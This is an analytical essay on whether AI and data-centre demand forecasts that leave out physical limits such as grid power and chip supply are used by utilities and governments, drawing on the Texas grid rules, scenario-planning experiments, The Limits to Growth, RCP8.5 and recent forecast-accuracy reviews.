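Not every project that fails to open is a phantom. Some of the developers whose AI projects Germany has held back to protect its grid presumably had the money and the customers. In a congested region, the share of past requests that led to a data centre reflects the grid's limits as well as the developers' intentions. A planner who uses that share to forecast demand will conclude that the region needs few new lines, and the lack of lines will then keep the share low. Connection rules that require deposits also help planners here, because they can see who is willing to pay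 while the grid is still full.

### Who pays for a wrong forecast

If a utility builds for data centres that never open, its other customers usually cover the cost. They can also lose money if a data centre opens but closes before the power plant built for it is paid off. London Economics International puts the working life of a data centre at about 15 years and that of a gas plant at 30 to 40. At the $2,400 per kilowatt that the head of the power company NextEra quoted in 2025, a 1 GW gas plant costs $2.4 billion. If the utility recovers this evenly over 30 years and the data centre closes after 15, it still has $1.2 billion to collect, or $1,200 from each of a million remaining customers. The loss is smaller if somebody else needs the power by then.

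Contracts can shift much of this risk to the developer, but their terms vary widely. Minimum bills range from 50% to 85% of the reserved capacity, and commitments range from one year to a proposed 30. Some technology companies have also argued for caution. In 2024, Microsoft urged Georgia's regulator to base near-term decisions on mature projects with firm commitments, because an inflated forecast could lead the state to build too many fossil-fuel plants.

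Building too little is also expensive. New customers, including factories unrelated to AI, have to wait for power, and as the IMF model showed, existing customers pay more because everyone is competing for the same supply. Utilities also miss a chance to lower bills, since a large customer that stays for decades helps pay for shared lines and power stations.

The new Texas rule reduces the first risk but increases the second. Developers of most data centres opening in 2032 have no reason to sign a connection agreement in 2026. A forecast that counts only signed agreements will leave those sites out, even though work on the power lines may have to start years before work on the buildings.

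## Whether leaving out physical limits keeps institutions from using a forecast

In June 2026 Texas regulators declined to plan around a 368 GW forecast that few people in the industry believed. Writers of AI scenarios might take a practical warning from this. If they ignore electricity, chips and data, the institutions they want to reach may not use their work at all. As an argument:

1. Planners know the physical limits of their own field.
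2. A forecast that ignores those limits looks careless to them.
3. They therefore set the whole forecast aside, including the parts that are sound.

If this is right, a grid engineer will dismiss a scenario that never mentions electrical transformers, even when including them would not have changed its result.

The first premise is true of grid engineers but not of most AI policymakers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) observes that policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention chips or power. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed several AI governance initiatives, which he presented as a response to the warning.

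The second premise is more plausible. In the opinion piece *AI Infrastructure Is Disrupting Energy Demand Forecasts* (Energy Intelligence, 2026), Ayman Akil, a director at the analytics company Clarivate, urges energy forecasters to track chip availability, grid connection requests, cooling needs and companies' commitments to build. Someone who thinks these matter will probably notice when an AI scenario omits them. But Akil criticises energy forecasters for overlooking AI, which is the opposite of criticising AI scenarios for leaving out physical limits.

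The third premise is the weakest, because a planner who notices a missing limit can often add it. A grid planner knows how much power the local network can deliver and can cap a demand projection at that level. The Texas commission did something similar when it dropped the total and kept the most mature projects. But utilities kept using forecasts that ignored chip supply, a limit outside their field.

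The third premise may hold better for narrative scenarios than for numerical ones, because narratives are harder to correct for physical limits. A planner can cap a figure in gigawatts, but can't easily work out how a two-year wait for power would change the date at which AI takes over research in AI 2027, or what governments would then do.

### Reading, citing and using

Officials don't cite every forecast they read, and a forecast they do cite may not change any decision. *Uptake* here means use in a decision or plan. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* distinguishes concrete use, where research directly influences a particular decision, from conceptual use, where ideas gradually become part of how people in a policy network think. Concrete use is hard to demonstrate because so many other things affect a decision.

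US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, which shows that a scenario with almost nothing about electricity can reach the top of a government. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance's stated concern was that China might not pause too, not that the scenario left out limits on power supply. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan that called for building data centres and power supply faster. None of this shows that the scenario changed policy, and a reader persuaded by its slowdown ending is unlikely to have written such a plan.

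The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, treats physical limits more directly. Its first full edition, from January 2025, considered whether limits on data, chips, capital and energy would slow the growth of training runs, and drew on Epoch AI's work to argue that rapid growth could continue to 2030. The 2026 edition says that progress by 2030 could continue at its current pace, accelerate if AI speeds up AI research, or slow or plateau, for example because of bottlenecks in data or energy. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 cover much the same range, from a stall to an acceleration.

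The British government's Office for Science prepared five scenarios for 2030 around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It built them from five uncertainties, one of which covers who owns AI systems, who has access to them and what constrains their availability. A minister can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in both a boom and a disappointment, but a grid company can't use them to size a power line because they don't include estimates of how many gigawatts each future needs or where.

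An official assessment cited Epoch AI's study, which accounted for physical limits. This fits the claim that leaving out such limits keeps institutions from using a forecast. But the study was also one of very few public estimates of how large training runs could become, and the assessment's writers needed such an estimate. They might have cited a cruder one if nothing better had existed.

### What makes expert work usable

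The most influential account of why officials use some research and ignore the rest comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that information needs three attributes at once:

- **Salience**: it bears on a choice the user actually faces, at the right time and scale.
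- **Credibility**: the user considers it scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- **Legitimacy**: the user thinks the process that produced it was fair and took different interests into account.

Each has a threshold, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little effect on the governments it was meant for, because its scientists asked questions those governments had little interest in. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

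The journal version of this work, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond those cases, including to local climate projections in *From regional climate models to usable information*.

For a utility, leaving a physical limit out of an AI forecast may hurt the forecast's salience, or relevance to the utility's decisions, more than its credibility. The utility needs to know how much power a region will need, in which year, and whether a new line would change the answer. A forecast that includes grid connections at least covers something the utility controls. A global forecast that handles chip supply perfectly is credible but of little use to the utility.

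Cash and colleagues also found that people who can't evaluate information themselves judge its credibility "by proxy", based on who took part, how they worked and whether they have been right before. A minister won't check a forecast's assumptions about turbines, but an adviser may ask someone in the energy department, and one dismissive reply could be enough to discredit the forecast. This seems the most likely way for an omission to do damage at the top of a government, though it would leave almost no trace in public documents.

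Adding physical limits can also make a forecast harder to use. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* warns that rigorous research can be too technical for practitioners to understand, and that researchers may simplify a question to suit their methods until it no longer matches the problem a manager faces. AI 2027 dealt with this by putting its chip and power calculations in a supplement, but many readers missed it.

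The framework explains failures better than it predicts them. Almost any ignored report will seem to lack enough salience, credibility or legitimacy to someone who already knows that it was ignored. To predict which AI forecasts a utility will use, researchers would have to score the three attributes beforehand, and the minimum level of each that a forecast needs varies from one issue to another.

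Institutions also ignore forecasts for reasons that have little to do with quality. Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* discusses disasters that people had enough information to anticipate. Precautions cost money now, while the benefit is a vague reduction in some future risk, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that didn't happen. Wright and Goodwin doubt that airlines would have paid to armour their cockpit doors before September 2001. A utility facing a forecast surge in AI demand is in a similar position, since it has to ask customers for money years before the data centres open. If it complains that the forecast leaves out electrical transformers, the complaint may be sincere, or the utility may be using it as a respectable justification for an earlier decision not to ask for the money.

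### Experiments on whether scenarios change judgment

Experiments can separate a scenario's effect from everything else going on in an institution, but there are few of them, and the early ones disagree. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less confident. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek had 186 people read one scenario, two conflicting scenarios or none, then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made them more confident, and conflict between the scenarios did not reduce this effect.

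Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are presented. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, so the measured improvement in quality may reflect their satisfaction with the exercise more than better decisions.

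All of these subjects were students. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked with people much closer to the planners in the argument, including company executives and government planners. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were considering real investments in ports, roads and railways over 30 years. Each expert judged the investments before seeing any scenario. Experts in the first two workshops judged them again after spending a morning on one scenario, and experts in all three did so after spending an afternoon comparing several.

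In the second workshop, 198 of 285 judgments (69%) changed by the end of the day. Average confidence hardly moved (from 0.811 to 0.814) because the changes cancelled out. After the morning session, 63% of the changed judgments about investments that suited the scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. Of the changed judgments about investments that the group considered wasteful in its scenario, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

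In the third workshop, 27 experts were asked how the government should invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The four options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions.

| Option | Before scenarios | After scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

A drop of 15 percentage points in one day is large enough to matter to a utility choosing between one large power station and several small contracts. But the workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some experts might have changed their answers just because they filled in the same questionnaire twice or spent a day talking to colleagues, even without any scenarios. The statistical tests also treat the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although only 27 people gave them, which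 makes the result look more certain than it is.

In the second workshop, experts who began completely certain changed only 37% of their judgments after the morning session, about half the overall rate of 71%. An engineer who is sure that the grid can't connect another 10 GW would presumably be hard to move too, whatever the scenario included. Certainty may make people resist changing their judgments, or the rate may be lower simply because someone already at the top of the scale can't become more confident.

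The closest evidence for the claim is a footnote in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, which reports that when Schoemaker asked people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes became narrower because they didn't believe the reasons. An unconvincing explanation can therefore make an extreme future seem less likely than no explanation would. A planner might react this way to a story about hundreds of gigawatts of AI that leaves out where the power would come from. But Schoemaker's subjects invented the reasons themselves, and he measured their confidence, not whether they would use somebody else's forecast.

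Planners may also mistake the unfamiliar for the impossible. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked three groups for extreme high and low values for outcomes connected with the coronavirus or the British housing market. One group's values had to be "probable", another's "plausible" and the third's "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar answers, and the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones. People seem to judge plausibility largely by what has happened before. In 2022, American utilities expected only 24 GW of growth over five years, so an engineer might well have called the later forecasts physically implausible when they were mainly unprecedented.

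None of these experiments tests whether leaving out physical limits makes an institution less likely to use a forecast, and no published study appears to. Such a study wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could give utility planners the same AI forecast with the same final number, randomly choose some to also receive a section on chips and grid connections, and ask everyone how much money they would commit. A third group should get an equally long section on something irrelevant, since a longer report may look more careful regardless of its content.

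### A model built on limits that economists rejected

Two historical cases provide partial tests. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) made physical limits central to its analysis. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used a computer model called World3, which linked population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the model, as people use up the best resources, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting the rest. Eventually it can't replace worn-out machines, and output falls. In the standard run, output falls in the first half of the 21st century and population declines later.

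World3 started with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows at a rate g and the stock would last s years without growth, it lasts:

years = ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g

A stock that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts only 60 if use grows 4% a year. Doubling the stock adds only 16 years. In the model, a larger stock also let industry grow until pollution, rather than depletion, caused the collapse.

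The book sold millions of copies. Sicco Mansholt, who became president of the European Commission that year, urged the Commission to act on the study and move away from economic growth as a goal, but the member states didn't adopt his programme. Many economists rejected the work outright. William Nordhaus made the best-known attack in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), which criticised Jay Forrester's earlier model, the basis for World3. He objected that the model's relationships did not come from empirical data, and that it did not properly account for technical progress or for prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and lead people to use less or find a substitute. Changing such assumptions could turn the model's predicted collapse into continued growth.

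Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread part of the model by comparing a single effect within it with real-world data that reflected several effects. They had a point about population, but it didn't answer the objection about prices. Nordhaus never claimed that resources were unlimited. In 1992 he estimated that resource and environmental constraints would take about 0.3 percentage points a year off economic growth, whereas in World3 such constraints eventually stopped growth.

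Later comparisons have been more favorable to the book. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington, using newer data in 2021, found a better match with two other runs. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technical progress and doesn't. The two runs are similar until about 2020, so the data support the model's account of growth but provide very little evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

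This case contradicts the simple version of the claim, since the model included physical limits and economists still dismissed it. The model left out prices and substitution, which economists study. Perhaps experts are hard on any forecast that omits what they know about, and physical limits matter only to readers who work with them. The case fits that broader version of the claim fairly well.

### A climate scenario with too much coal

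RCP8.5 is one of four standard pathways that climate researchers adopted around 2010. It is named for the extra heating it reaches by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre, with coal use rising to roughly five times today's level. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that such pathways relied on outdated ideas about how much coal people could mine and would want to burn. They called that much coal use exceptionally unlikely and said RCP8.5 shouldn't be a benchmark for policy studies.

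Thousands of papers used RCP8.5 anyway, many of them as "business as usual". The American government's 2018 climate assessment used it as one of its two main scenarios. Britain's Met Office produced its most detailed national projections only for RCP8.5, so a council or water company that wanted them had little choice but to use that scenario. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the scenario was highly salient because data were ready for almost any place and question. Most of its users studied floods, crops or heatwaves, and had no particular reason to check its assumptions about coal.

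The scenario's defenders had reasonable arguments. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues pointed out in 2020 that cumulative emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters replied that the close match depended on emissions from land use, and that fossil emissions were already on a lower path. As with *The Limits to Growth*, agreement in the early years is weak evidence about 2100. Defenders also argued that a high-emissions run makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation, and that a planner testing a flood barrier may want an extreme case regardless of its cause. The world could also reach the same warming with less coal if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. These other arguments support using the scenario as a stress test but don't justify calling it business as usual.

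In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that criticised federal agencies for relying on the RCP8.5 scenario, partly because its coal use exceeded estimates of recoverable reserves. Official documents rarely cite a physical limit as grounds for objecting to a scenario. The order came eight years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's critique, from an administration that already opposed most climate policy. Cash and colleagues cite related work observing that opponents of an assessment's conclusions will seize on whatever is uncertain or disputed in it. Institutions used RCP8.5 for more than a decade despite its implausible coal use, but that flaw gave the scenario's opponents a good argument when they wanted to challenge it.

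The same could happen to an AI forecast that leaves out power lines. A government that likes the forecast's conclusion may never ask about them, and a later government can cite the omission to dismiss the rest of the forecast if it dislikes the conclusion.

### Credible forecasts and accurate ones

Whether institutions trust a forecast is a separate question from whether they should. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies, whom many people suspect of hype, were only slightly too optimistic.

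| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

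An institution that chose its forecasters by reputation would have done badly in this case. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts because, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. A planner who rejected it for leaving out grid connections would have lost one of the better guides to AI progress. The planner could also have used its chip forecast, which held up, without relying on its estimate of electricity use, which was far too low.

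Todd's scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss and graded himself along with everyone else, though he is frank about his misses. Revenue is the only forecast on which he thinks he may have been too optimistic, with a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses a different group more favorably. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. It was fairly close on most other benchmarks but underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Todd far underestimated progress on FrontierMath, even though he was more bullish than most of his own panel, so the forecast an institution received depended heavily on whom it asked.

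Accurate forecasts may also be getting easier to obtain. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasting agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on one standard test, and that they held five of the top ten places in a large forecasting competition in August. Utilities and ministries would still have to decide whether to believe the agents' forecasts, and if an agent can't explain where the electricity will come from, they might raise the same objections they would to a human author.

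Most of what Todd scored concerns capabilities and revenue over a year and a half, too short a period for lead times to matter much. His results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts for 2031, where the missing limits that planners complain about are much more likely to make the number wrong.
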